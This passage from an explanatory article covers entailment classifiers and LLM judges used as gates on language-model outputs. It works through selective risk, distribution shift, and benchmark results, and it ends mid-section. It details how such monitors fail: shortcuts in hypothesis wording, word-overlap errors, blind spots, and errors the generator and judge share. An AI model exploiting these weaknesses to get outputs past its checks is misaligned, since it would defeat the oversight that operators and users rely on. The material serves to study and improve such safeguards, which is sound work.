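# Natural-language-inference judges as safety gates for language-model outputs: failure on unfamiliar text, shared errors and data requirements

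## What an entailment judge is and how it gates output

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether a text taken as given, the premise, supports another statement, the hypothesis. Researchers designed the task to measure how well machines understand language. Engineers now also use it to filter the output of language models, so that an answer reaches the user only if some trusted text supports it.

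An entailment judge is any model that decides whether a premise supports a hypothesis. The generator is the language model whose outputs the judge scores. The gate is the rule that releases an output if the judge's score passes a threshold and otherwise withholds it.

### The three labels

Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, explained the labels to crowdworkers with a photo caption, "Two dogs are running through a field." With that caption as the premise, a hypothesis can stand in one of three relations to it:

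- Entailment: the hypothesis is true if the premise is. "There are animals outdoors."
- Neutral: the premise leaves the hypothesis open. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."
- Contradiction: the hypothesis is false if the premise is true. "The pets are sitting on a couch."

The Stanford NLP Group's *The Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) Corpus* defines the task over two ordered texts. The order matters because "Dogs are in a field" entails "Animals are outdoors", but not the reverse. The relation is also looser than logical consequence. A premise entails a hypothesis if an ordinary reader of the premise, drawing on background knowledge, would conclude that the hypothesis is very probably true.

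People can disagree about which label applies. Bowman and colleagues give the example of two sentences, one about a boat sinking in the Pacific and the other about a boat sinking in the Atlantic. The pair is a contradiction if both sentences describe the same sinking, and neutral if they don't. This dispute doesn't matter for most gates, because neither label counts as support. *MiniCheck* (2024), which presents a small model for checking claims against documents, merges the two into a single "unsupported" class. The distinction between neutral and entailment does affect what a gate releases, and Bowman and colleagues' annotators agreed least about neutral pairs. Their agreement beyond chance (Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect) was 0.60 for neutral, 0.72 for entailment and 0.77 for contradiction.

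The dataset behind those figures is SNLI, which has 570,152 pairs. The main hand-labelled collections before 2015 held a few thousand examples at most. About 2,500 crowdworkers saw photo captions without the photos and, for each, wrote one caption that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The sentences are short, with premises averaging 14 words and hypotheses 8. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) objected in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* that captions describe concrete visible scenes, so time, belief and possibility hardly come up. Their dataset, MultiNLI, has 433,000 pairs from ten genres, including government reports, telephone calls and fiction. Only five of the genres appear in the training data, so that the other five can test models on unfamiliar text.

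### From a text pair to a verdict

An entailment classifier is a judge trained for this one task, usually a small encoder model (a network that turns text into a vector of numbers). It takes the premise and the hypothesis as one sequence with a marker between them. A final layer turns the resulting vector into three scores, *z* for each label, and the softmax function converts these into probabilities that sum to 1:

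*p*(label) = exp(*z*<sub>label</sub>) / [exp(*z*<sub>entailment</sub>) + exp(*z*<sub>neutral</sub>) + exp(*z*<sub>contradiction</sub>)]

Scores of 2, 1 and −1, for instance, become probabilities of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04.

A gate needs a single score from the classifier's output. *Revisiting NLI* (Balamurali and Cheng, 2025) uses the entailment probability, while *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2023) uses 1 minus the contradiction probability. The choice matters most when the neutral probability is high. If the classifier gives a pair 0.15 for entailment, 0.80 for neutral and 0.05 for contradiction, the pair scores 0.15 by the first method and 0.95 by the second. A gate built on the second method would release the statement even though the source neither supports nor contradicts it.

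An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to give the same verdict. The prompt contains both texts and instructions to decide whether the first supports the second. The model writes its verdict, sometimes after written reasoning, and a program extracts it. To set a threshold, engineers also need a score. They can prompt the model for one or use the probability it gave to the verdict word. These scores can be too close together to use. In *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026), the top probabilities of Gemma-4-31B were so close to 1 that the benchmark's risk-guaranteeing procedure found no threshold at which the model's decisions could pass.

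A classifier can match or outperform an LLM judge. Balamurali and Cheng had people mark 3,000 model-written answers as right or wrong, then compared automatic judges with the human verdicts. An off-the-shelf classifier and GPT-4o, a 2024 model, each agreed with the people on about 83.6% of answers. (The paper's abstract gives 89.9%, but its results table does not support that figure.) Llama-3.1-8B, prompted as an LLM judge, agreed on only 56%, and its verdicts had almost no correlation with the human ones.

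### A gate, step by step

Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* documents a commercial service of this kind. Its running example uses two short texts about the film *Titanic* as the source.

1. The generator answers. Its answer is that James Cameron directed *Titanic* and that the film starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet.
2. The system splits the answer into claims. Google Cloud treats each sentence as one claim and skips sentences with nothing to check, such as "Here is what I found." Finer splits are possible: *MiniCheck* breaks a single sentence about airlines into four atomic facts.
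3. The judge scores each claim against the source. Google Cloud requires the facts to entail the whole claim. Winslet was in the film and Pitt was not, so the casting claim gets no citation at all. Where there are several documents, *MiniCheck* counts a claim as supported if any one of them supports it.
4. The system combines the claim scores. The *Titanic* answer gets 0.54, since Google Cloud's overall score roughly tracks the fraction of claims with support. Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, instead lets the worst-supported sentence set the score.
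5. The gate releases the answer or withholds it. In AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, a threshold of 0.7 means that the service blocks any response scoring lower, and the operator can have a fixed message appear in its place.

The fourth step determines whether the gate releases the Brad Pitt answer. With a threshold of 0.5, the gate would release it if it used Google Cloud's score, but would almost certainly withhold it if it used the lowest sentence score.

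A gate can withhold part of an output rather than all of it. *LabourCrew* (2026), a system for questions of labour law, drops the claims that fall below its threshold and drafts its opinion from the rest. Checking claims individually can require many judgements, however. *MiniCheck* cites biographies of 110 to 150 words that contain 26 to 41 atomic facts each, so checking every fact against five documents takes 130 to 205 judgements per biography.

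### Three things to check an answer against

The most common premise is a retrieved document. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search step finds relevant documents and the generator writes its answer from them. The judge then takes the documents as the premise and each claim in the answer as a hypothesis. *HALT-RAG* (Goswami and Kurra, 2025) adds such a check after generation. It cuts the text into windows of 320 tokens (words or parts of words) and scores them with two classifiers. This kind of gate checks whether the documents support a claim, not whether the claim is true, so a claim that repeats an error in the documents passes. It also does not check whether the answer is relevant to the question. AWS gives the example of a user who asks for the capital of Japan and is told that London is the capital of the UK. The source fully supports that answer, so AWS computes a separate relevance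 score.

Checking against a reference answer requires someone to have written the correct answer beforehand. Live questions rarely come with one, so this check is mainly used to test generators and label data. Lee and colleagues make the generated answer the premise and the reference the hypothesis. This order suits wordy models, because a long answer that contains the short correct one still entails it. But an answer that states the right fact and then adds a false one also entails the reference, so the judge can mark it correct.

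The remaining use needs no outside text. The generator answers the same question several times, and the judge tests whether the answers support one another, on the theory that a model inventing facts will invent different ones each time. SelfCheckGPT is the best-known method of this type. However, a generator that repeats the same mistake will pass, because agreement between samples shows only that the generator is consistent. Sinha tried a baseline in the style of SelfCheckGPT on HaluEval, a benchmark of false answers written by ChatGPT. The threshold that caught 94.5% of the false answers also flagged every correct one.

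### The rates that describe a gate

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) sets out the standard measures for a model that may decline to answer. Coverage is the share of cases the model accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. For a gate, the generator's error rate and the shares of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts determine both measures.

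Take 1,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong. The judge accepts 25% of the wrong ones and 90% of the correct ones.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base error rate (μ) | share of all outputs that are wrong before gating | 20% |
| False-accept rate (*a*) | share of wrong outputs that the judge accepts | 25% |
| True-accept rate (*t*) | share of correct outputs that the judge accepts | 90% |
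| False-reject rate (1 − *t*) | share of correct outputs that the judge rejects | 10% |
| Coverage | share of all outputs that the gate releases | 77% |
| Selective risk | share of released outputs that are wrong | 6.5% |

The gate releases 50 wrong answers (25% of 200) and 720 correct ones (90% of 800), 770 in all. Of those 770, the 50 wrong ones make up 6.5%. In symbols:

coverage = μ*a* + (1 − μ)*t*

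selective risk = μ*a* / (μ*a* + (1 − μ)*t*)

So this gate cuts the error rate from 20% to 6.5%, and pays for it with 80 correct answers that no user sees.

If the target for selective risk (*r*) is 5%, the gate misses it. The usual remedy is to choose a higher threshold using a calibration set of labelled outputs. Raising the threshold lowers both *a* and *t*, which helps only if the judge's scores rank wrong answers below right ones. Geifman and El-Yaniv used an image classifier that was about 93.5% accurate on the CIFAR-10 dataset and got the error rate below 1% while still accepting 78% of the images.

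A text gate may not achieve as good a trade-off. The 50 wrong answers it released are shared errors, meaning that the generator made them and the judge accepted them. Some may score as high as the best correct answers. The blind-spot share (*s*) is the fraction of the generator's errors that the judge accepts at every usable threshold. If the judge accepts 30 of the 200 wrong answers at every usable threshold, *s* is 15%, and no usable threshold will remove them.

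### Other meanings of "coverage"

The word causes confusion between papers. Goswami and Kurra use it for the share of cases on which their system does not abstain, and *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* uses it for the accepted share. Both uses match the definition above.

In papers on conformal prediction, "coverage" has a different meaning. A conformal method outputs a set of candidate answers, and coverage is the probability that the set contains the true one. The method guarantees that this probability is at least a chosen level, say 90%. In *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the guarantee is "marginal", meaning that it holds on average over random draws of the data, and not for each individual question. High coverage alone doesn't make a set useful, since a set of every possible answer would have perfect coverage.

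Some work on error detection uses "coverage" to mean the share of errors caught. Sinha reports 94.5% coverage on HaluEval for a combined detector that includes an entailment score, and a false-positive rate of 100%. Used as a gate, that detector would withhold every correct answer and release only the 5.5% of false answers it missed. Since about half of the test answers were false, it would release about 3% of all answers, which is its coverage in the gating sense, and all of them would be false, a selective risk of 100%.

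### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train, test or calibrate a judge and the data the judge receives in use. There are several kinds of shift, and a single deployment can involve all of them.

A new domain is the best-known kind of unfamiliar text. Williams and colleagues tested ESIM, then one of the strongest entailment classifiers, on SNLI's photo captions. It scored 86.7% when trained on SNLI and 60.7% when trained on MultiNLI. Yet within MultiNLI it did almost as well on genres absent from training (72.1%) as on familiar ones (72.3%), so a change of genre does not necessarily reduce accuracy by itself. A change of language can also make a model less accurate. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) tested a language model on XNLI, a multilingual entailment dataset, and kept the most confident half of its verdicts in each language.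 Of those, 8% were wrong in English and 29% in Urdu.

The generator also changes whenever an operator upgrades the model behind a product. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), LLM judges assessed answers to HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. With a 20% limit on risk, the larger judges could keep more than 80% of their verdicts on answers from Qwen-8B, but the best judge kept 53% on answers from the stronger Llama-70B.

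Inputs can also differ from the training data in length and format. A classifier trained on SNLI's 14-word premises may be given a source of 100,000 characters, the most that AWS accepts. Goswami and Kurra's system reached an F1 score (which balances missed errors against false alarms) of 0.98 on short question-answer pairs but 0.74 on dialogue. They attribute the drop to their fixed windows, which cut off earlier turns of the conversation. That is plausible, but the task changed as well as the length.

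A judge that does well in testing can fail on new types of error. Sinha first made false answers by swapping in answers from other questions, and the combined detector caught 95.8% of them with no false alarms. The same method had a 100% false-positive rate on HaluEval, with its threshold reset on that benchmark's own errors. HaluEval's false answers, which ChatGPT wrote, stayed on topic and close to the source's wording, so their scores overlapped with those of correct answers.

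A higher base error rate raises selective risk even when the judge is as good as before. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) found that the average error rate of the same five models ranged from 3% on extracting structured data to 80% on open-domain questions scored by exact match. With *a* still at 25% and *t* at 90%, the formula gives a selective risk of 0.9% at the lower rate and 53% at the higher one. Kotte also applied thresholds from one dataset to another in cases where the base error rate exceeded the target, and the gated outputs missed the target in 14 of 16 transfers.

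## Choosing a judge and stating what it must decide

Nobody can tell whether a verdict is right until someone has written down what the judge must decide. The word "supported" is ambiguous enough that two operators running the same judge on the same answer can reasonably want opposite verdicts.

### The decision specification

Suppose a parent asks a museum's chatbot: "I'm bringing my eight-year-old on Saturday. Do we both need tickets, and is there lunch?" The search step finds two passages on the museum's website. One reads "Children under 12 enter free." The other reads "The museum is in central Lyon. Adult tickets are on sale at the door." The generator replies with three claims:

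1. Your child gets in free.
2. You can buy your own ticket at the door, in euros.
3. The café serves lunch until three.

The verdict on the free ticket depends on what counts as the premise. The website gives the age limit, but only the parent's message gives the child's age. If the premise is the retrieved text alone, the claim is neutral. FACTS Grounding, a benchmark for answers based on documents, uses a wider premise. In Google DeepMind's (2024) published example, the instructions restrict the generator to the prompt, which contains both the document and the user's request.

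The claim about euros needs two facts that neither passage contains: Lyon is in France, and France uses the euro. SNLI's definition of entailment lets the reader supply such background knowledge, so a classifier trained on SNLI may let it through whether the operator wants that or not. Forbidding it is sensible for drug doses and probably silly for museum tickets. Strictness has a price, as Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, found with a commercial fact-checking engine that they sell. In a sample of 30 errors on WiCE, a set of Wikipedia claims paired with cited sources, most of the engine's own misses came from rejecting fair paraphrases or holding out over a trivial missing detail. (AI agents read the sample, and no person checked their reading.)

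The café claim is neutral, since neither passage mentions a café. A gate that rejects only contradictions would release it. If the gate exists to stop invented details, it has to reject neutral claims too. Goswami and Kurra found some evidence that entailment scores matter more than contradiction scores. Removing the entailment scores from their detector lowered F1 on summaries by 4.5 points, while removing the contradiction scores lowered it by 2.1. They add that this may be because HaluEval contains more unsupported statements than contradicted ones.

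Under the strictest settings, all three claims fail. If the parent's message counts as evidence and common knowledge may fill gaps, two pass. The operator must then decide whether to reject the whole reply because of the café claim or remove only that claim.

The specification should also cover relevance, which entailment doesn't test. FACTS Grounding's judges check whether a response addresses the request before they check whether the document fully supports it, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. The specification should also say what happens when the judge returns no usable verdict. Hobbs and Hinson counted refusals and unreadable replies as "not supported", which is the safe default for a gate.

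### Combining the claim scores

The strict way to score an answer is to take the best passage for each claim, and then the worst claim in the answer:

*S* = min<sub>*i*</sub> max<sub>*j*</sub> *e*(*p*<sub>*j*</sub>, *c*<sub>*i*</sub>)

Here *e*(*p*<sub>*j*</sub>, *c*<sub>*i*</sub>) is the judge's entailment score with passage *j* as the premise and claim *i* as the hypothesis. Say the museum adds the parent's message to each passage and allows common knowledge, and the judge returns these scores:

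| Claim | Admission passage | Location passage | Best passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child gets in free | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.94 |
| Ticket at the door, in euros | 0.08 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Café serves lunch until three | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The minimum score is 0.12 and the average is 0.65. With a threshold of 0.6, the answer containing the invented lunch would be released if the gate used the average, but withheld if it used the minimum. An invented claim also lowers the average less in a longer answer. Nine sound claims scored at 0.9 and one invented claim scored at 0.1 still average 0.82.

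People also seem to average across sentences. Human annotators usually give a summary one label, faithful or not, and the official definition says that a single unsupported sentence makes it unfaithful. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) had five language models judge each sentence, then tested whether the average or the minimum of those judgements matched the human labels better. The average matched better for all five models on two of four benchmarks, and for three of the five on the other two. Model errors could explain this result, because one mistaken sentence verdict moves a minimum much more than an average. They therefore checked 492 sentences by hand, and every model's error rate was below the level at which their test would become unreliable. More direct evidence comes from summaries that people had called faithful although all five models flagged at least one sentence.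 A reviewer looked at 78 of the flagged sentences and found 61 of them unfaithful. An operator who tunes a threshold on one human label per answer may therefore get a gate that tolerates single errors, even if the specification forbids them.

Taking the minimum over claims can reject correct answers. One of the judges Hobbs and Hinson tested accepts 89% of supported claims. If its mistakes on different claims were independent, an answer with ten claims, all of them correct, would pass only about 32% of the time. Taking the maximum over passages can let unsupported claims through. If an irrelevant passage has a 2% chance of scoring above the threshold, 20 such passages give an invented claim a 33% chance of passing. The maximum also uses the score of only one passage per claim, so it can miss evidence spread over several passages.

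### What support does not establish

A source can support a claim that is false or an answer that is harmful. If the museum's website still gives last year's age limit, the gate will release that outdated limit. A chemistry text that correctly explains how to make a toxic gas entails an accurate summary of the method, so the gate will release that summary too.

These are different tasks, and a judge can be good at one and poor at another. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, tested six models on five types of error. They scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad items caught and the share of good items passed, on which guessing would score 50%. One model, jev, scored 82.5% at spotting claims that conflict with a supplied source or lack its support, but 61.8% at spotting violated instructions. Another, gpt-6-luna,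 scored 82.7% on fabricated facts but 64.0% on source conflicts, so a high score on general factual errors would not have justified using it to check outputs against a document.

### Safety rules as hypotheses

An entailment judge can check for harm if someone writes the standard as a sentence about the output. The reply becomes the premise, and the hypothesis describes a violation, such as "This reply recommends a dose of a prescription drug." The gate's rule is then reversed, so it withholds the reply if the judge finds entailment and releases it if the verdict is neutral. If the hypothesis instead describes compliance, such as "This reply tells the user to see a doctor," the gate withholds the reply on a neutral verdict. This second wording fails in the safer direction, but not every rule can be written that way.

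Real policies contain many interacting rules. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 1,000 conversations with three written policies of increasing difficulty, with 61,699 distinct rules overall. The easiest policies average 16 rules that a judge can check independently. The middle ones add exceptions and conditions. In one conversation about compiling a named person's social-media posts, the user asks about including location data, which triggers a condition requiring written consent. The hardest policies restate such structures in invented terminology, so that a model cannot rely on what it has already learned about safety. The judge must name every rule the conversation violates and no others. The table gives the percentage of cases in which it did so.

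| Judge and procedure | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented terminology |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8 | 51.5 | 12.1 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, whole policy at once | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, one rule at a time | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |

Once rules began to interact, the smaller model, which is built for custom policies, did much better when it checked one rule at a time. This procedure requires more model calls. It also requires someone to identify beforehand which exceptions and conditions apply to each rule, as the benchmark's builders had done.

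Many mistakes came from matching keywords. GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a prohibited statement as the chatbot's own when the chatbot had only quoted or denied it. When judging exceptions, models tended to focus on one phrase that resembled the trigger and miss context showing that the exception didn't apply. GPT-5.5 also declined to judge 7.9% of cases when given whole policies, and the scores exclude those cases.

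These scores require a model to find the exact set of violated rules, which is stricter than many gates need. A typical case violates five to seven rules, and a gate that withholds an output on any violation has to find only one. The exact set matters when different violations call for different responses. Some of the errors may also come from wrong labels, since the labels were set by majority vote among language models. Experts agreed with more than 90% of the labels they sampled, but one wrong label is enough to make a correct answer for the whole case count as wrong. The models tested predate the GPT-6 family, so current models may do better.

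### Grading answers against references

When a reference answer exists, the judge can compare the two answers directly, with the generated answer as the premise. This is difficult when the reference is short. In one of Balamurali and Cheng's examples, the question is whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, and the reference is "yes". No premise can entail a bare "yes", so the researchers put the question into both texts. Across their tests, scoring methods that included the question did consistently better than those that compared only the answers.

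Classifiers can also miss a correct name or number buried in a long answer. Balamurali and Cheng added a flag that equals 1 if the reference appears word for word in the answer, and fitted the weights of the flag and the entailment score on 5,000 HotpotQA questions. Agreement with people rose only slightly, from 83.6% to 84.5%. The flag also equals 1 for the answer "It was not Paris" when the reference is "Paris". The combined method still misses partly correct answers and answers that take several steps.

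*Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) supports the same conclusion on a related task. In its tests on deliberately altered answers, LLM judges generally did worse than methods that split an answer into sentences and check each one. A pipeline that used an open-weight model to split the answers and an entailment classifier to check the sentences was an attractive alternative to one built on GPT-4o-mini.

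### Kinds of judge

A general entailment classifier is trained on sentence pairs, and the one Balamurali and Cheng used was trained on 885,242 pairs from several datasets. Such a classifier takes little compute to run, but it has to process a long document in pieces. Goswami and Kurra note that they cannot detect an inconsistency that spans two of their 320-token windows.

Specialised fact-checkers adapt the same idea to documents. Lin, Menke and colleagues (2026), in *Divide-Prompt-Refine*, describe three that they used to score machine-written biomedical abstracts:

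- SummaC pairs every source sentence with every answer sentence, scores each pair for entailment, and uses a small learned layer to combine the scores. A 40-sentence source and a five-sentence answer take 200 scorings.
- AlignScore (125 million parameters in the version they ran) cuts the source into overlapping chunks of about 350 tokens. It takes the best chunk for each answer sentence and then averages over sentences, so one invented sentence lowers the score without sinking it.
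- MiniCheck (770 million parameters) gives each sentence a yes-or-no verdict. It learned from synthetic examples that require a model to check several facts against several sentences.

MiniCheck, SummaC and AlignScore can disagree. Lin and colleagues ran their system on a second dataset, where its abstracts reused less of the source's wording. MiniCheck's average score fell from 0.89 to 0.79 and SummaC's from 0.57 to 0.41, while AlignScore's stayed at about 0.76. They conclude that MiniCheck penalises paraphrase even when the facts are right. But their evidence that the facts are right is AlignScore's steady score, and AlignScore may have missed real errors.

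An LLM judge can take the whole document and the claim in one prompt, and the operator can write the specification into that prompt. But checking a response with GPT-4 can easily cost more than ten times as much as producing it, according to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*. Running the whole benchmark cost up to $100 with GPT-4 and as little as $1 with small models.

In 2026 several companies began selling decision models, which fall between classifiers and LLM judges. They accept any question with a fixed set of answers and return a probability for each answer rather than text. Based on Liu and colleagues' figures, checking responses against a source cost about $4.10 per thousand checks with gpt-6-sol, an LLM judge, and about 3 cents with Perplexity's decision model, pplx. Gpt-6-sol averaged 2.0 seconds per call and pplx averaged 0.34, and their accuracy was practically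 equal.

| Kind of judge | Text per scoring | Can follow a written specification? | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| General entailment classifier | a few hundred tokens | no | low |
| Specialised fact-checker | a sentence or chunk, with scores then combined | no | low, but rises with document length |
| Decision model | whole document | yes, as a closed question | low |
| LLM judge | whole document | yes | about 100 times that of the cheapest decision model |

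A judge that can read a whole document may still judge it poorly. One decision model in Hobbs and Hinson's tests had a balanced accuracy of 80.2% on sources under 200 words and 74.7% on sources of 800 words or more. The mix of datasets differs between the two groups, so length may not explain all of the drop.

### LLM-AggreFact

The main public comparison of these judges is LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 datasets in which people labelled whether a document supports a claim. Its test set has 29,320 claims. More than half (16,371) come from one dataset, RAGTruth, so the leaderboard computes balanced accuracy for each dataset and averages the 11 scores with equal weight.

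On 15 November 2026 the five highest published averages belonged to decision models: nimble-v4-max with 79.5%, Clef with 79.0%, Decider v1.2 and Jev 1.13.0 with 78.7% each, and d1-ultra with 78.5%. Hobbs and Hinson scored their engine at 79.51%. The engine gives each part of a claim to two decision models, adds a general language model unless both are confident that the source supports the claim, and counts a contradiction only if two models agree. The 95% interval for that score, 78.5% to 80.5%, covers all five averages, so their order means very little. Hobbs and Hinson published the engine's verdict on every claim but kept the models and prompts secret, so others can check the score but can't rerun the engine.

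Progress on the leaderboard has been slow. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B led when the leaderboard's introduction came out, and Director-AI's *Benchmarks*, a guardrail developer's own page, lists it at 77.4% and FactCG, with only 0.4 billion parameters, at 77.2%. The labels may be part of the reason. Zhang, Feng and Zhou tested five models on multi-sentence claims from LLM-AggreFact, excluding its CNN news portion. All five models flagged at least one sentence in 40% of the items that people had marked as faithful, and the reviewer upheld 22 of the 28 flags checked. A judge that applies the strict rule correctly loses points on such items. ExpertQA may have a similar problem, since every leading system scores about 60% on it.

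A single average also hides that splitting an answer can catch more errors on one dataset and reject more supported claims on another. AggreFact-CNN pairs full news articles with summaries of several sentences, often with one wrong detail. Hobbs and Hinson's engine, which splits the summaries, caught 33 of the 57 unsupported ones, while one of its decision models, reading each summary whole, caught 21. On WiCE, the engine kept 71% of supported claims and that model kept 88%.

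### Why 80% balanced accuracy is not a risk figure

Balanced accuracy is (*t* + 1 − *a*)/2. Selective risk depends on *a*, *t* and the base error rate μ, but balanced accuracy leaves out μ and is the same for many different pairs of *a* and *t*.

Changing μ can change a gate's selective risk even when the judge stays the same. Hobbs and Hinson's engine has a balanced accuracy of 90.6% on REVEAL, its best dataset, and 76.5% on AggreFact-CNN. REVEAL has 400 supported claims and 1,310 unsupported ones. A gate built on the engine would release 384 supported claims and about 193 unsupported ones, a selective risk of 33%. On AggreFact-CNN, which has 501 supported claims and 57 unsupported ones, it would release 476 and 24, a selective risk of 4.8%. The selective risk is seven times higher on REVEAL, despite the better balanced accuracy, because three quarters of REVEAL's claims are unsupported.

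Differences in *a* and *t* matter as much. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, Do Rosario and Atef (2026) found that a decision model and a leading LLM were statistically tied in accuracy on 495 LLM-AggreFact claims but made different errors. The table below is calculated from Liu and colleagues' results on source conflicts and two base error rates, 6.5% and 19.2%. These are the lowest and highest rates that Hobbs and Hinson cite for the newest models of four large developers on Vectara's October 2026 leaderboard for summarising documents.

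| Judge | Balanced accuracy | *a* | *t* | Selective risk, μ = 6.5% | Selective risk, μ = 19.2% | Coverage, μ = 19.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pplx | 82.7% | 31.5% | 96.8% | 2.2% | 7.2% | 84% |
| jev | 82.5% | 20.6% | 85.6% | 1.6% | 5.4% | 73% |
| gpt-6-sol | 82.7% | 5.9% | 71.2% | 0.6% | 1.9% | 59% |

With the less accurate generator, only one of the three judges meets the 5% target, and it does so by withholding about two answers in five. The other two judges' failure could not have been predicted from their benchmark scores. An operator who cares more about coverage, and whose generator is already wrong only 6.5% of the time, would probably prefer pplx, which is also about 120 times cheaper than gpt-6-sol.

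For all these rates, the judges chose whichever verdict had the higher probability, which amounts to a threshold of 0.5. Part of the difference between pplx and gpt-6-sol may therefore come from where each model's scores fall relative to that threshold. A stricter threshold might lower pplx's false-accept rate, but balanced accuracy at one threshold doesn't show by how much, or how many more correct answers the judge would reject.

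## How trained entailment classifiers fail on unfamiliar text

A judge's false-accept and true-accept rates hold only for text like the text they were measured on. Entailment classifiers have mostly been tested on held-out pairs from the dataset they were trained on. Those pairs come from the same crowdworkers following the same instructions, so a classifier that has learned the workers' habits instead of the task will still score well on them but will do worse on text from elsewhere.

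### Cues in the hypothesis alone

SNLI's crowdworkers had to invent three hypotheses for every caption, and many settled into routines. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) illustrates three of these routines with the hypotheses written for one caption, "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." The entailed hypothesis makes the details vaguer: "There are at least three people on a loading dock." The neutral one adds a motive, that the woman sells the sticks "to help provide for her family". The contradiction adds a "not": "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks."

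These routines let a classifier guess the label without the premise. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on hypotheses alone, and it was right on 67% of SNLI's test pairs and about 53% of MultiNLI's. Always choosing the most common label would be right on about 35%. "Animal" and "outdoors" pointed to entailment, "tall" and "because" to neutral, and "nobody", "sleeping" and "cat" to contradiction. "Cat" was probably on the list because so many of the photos showed dogs. The researchers partly blame the instructions, which include a worked example about two dogs in a field with "animals outdoors" in its entailed hypothesis and "to catch a stick" in its neutral one.

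They then split each test set into the pairs that this premise-blind classifier got right (easy) and the pairs it got wrong (hard). DIIN, the best of the three full classifiers they tested, scored 93.4% on the easy pairs in SNLI and 72.7% on the hard ones. In MultiNLI, it scored 87.6% and 64.1%. Cues may not explain the whole gap, because some of the easy pairs are easy for a legitimate reason, such as "animal" following from "dog".

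Label cues in the hypothesis helped later classifiers just as much. In *Dissecting vocabulary biases datasets through statistical testing and automated data augmentation* (2023), the pretrained encoder ELECTRA-small scored 69.4% on SNLI from the hypothesis alone and 88.3% with both the premise and the hypothesis. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports label cues in hypotheses written by language models too.

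*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) argues that a verdict should depend on both the premise and the hypothesis. This matters more in a gate than on a benchmark, because the generator writes every hypothesis. If vague wording raises the entailment score, "Some visitors get in free" is more likely to be released than "Visitors under 12 get in free", even when the source supports neither. Deleting training pairs whose wording gives away the label doesn't reliably help. Once the contradictions containing "no" are removed, the word appears mostly in neutral and entailed pairs and becomes a cue for those labels.

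### Word overlap mistaken for entailment

A premise can contain every word of a hypothesis without entailing it. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that classifiers accept such pairs because they rely on three shortcuts. Each shortcut in this table is a special case of the one above it, so each count includes the cases counted in the rows below.

| Shortcut | A pair it gets wrong | MultiNLI training pairs that fit it | Pairs that break it |
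|---|---|---|---|
| Any hypothesis built from the premise's words is entailed | The doctor was paid by the actor → The doctor paid the actor | 2,158 | 261 |
| Any unbroken run of the premise's words is entailed | The doctor near the actor danced → The actor danced | 1,274 | 72 |
| Any complete clause or phrase in the premise is entailed | If the artist slept, the actor ran → The artist slept | 1,004 | 58 |

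Training on MultiNLI therefore does little to stop a classifier from using the shortcuts. To detect them, McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS, with 1,000 sentence pairs from each of 30 templates. The shortcut gives the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the rest.

Four classifiers trained on MultiNLI, including ESIM and the then state-of-the-art encoder BERT, almost always recognised true entailments. On pairs where shared words wrongly suggest entailment, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases. A gate with those rates would release nearly every correct claim, but also more than nine in ten of the wrong ones. BERT scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

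McCoy and colleagues attribute much of the failure to the training data. BERT does well on tests of subject-verb agreement, so it has information about who did what, but MultiNLI did too little to train it to use that information. Adding HANS-style pairs to the training set made the failures less severe.

Although the HANS sentences are stilted, generated answers can contain the same kind of error. A summary reuses words from its source and may attribute one person's action to another.

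Larger models do better on HANS, though not well. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, trained models of up to 32 billion parameters on entailment pairs. The best HANS accuracy was 66.7%, where guessing gets 50%. However, they trained each model on only 128 pairs, and a classifier trained on hundreds of thousands may behave differently.

### The same reasoning in different words

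HANS changes the meaning of a sentence while keeping its words. Other tests rewrite a sentence pair in ways that shouldn't confuse a competent reader, and earlier tests of this kind found accuracy losses of 14 to 30%. But rewriting often changes the grammar or the word overlap too, so it was hard to tell what caused a loss. *MERGE* (Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze, 2025) introduced a gentler test that keeps both the same.

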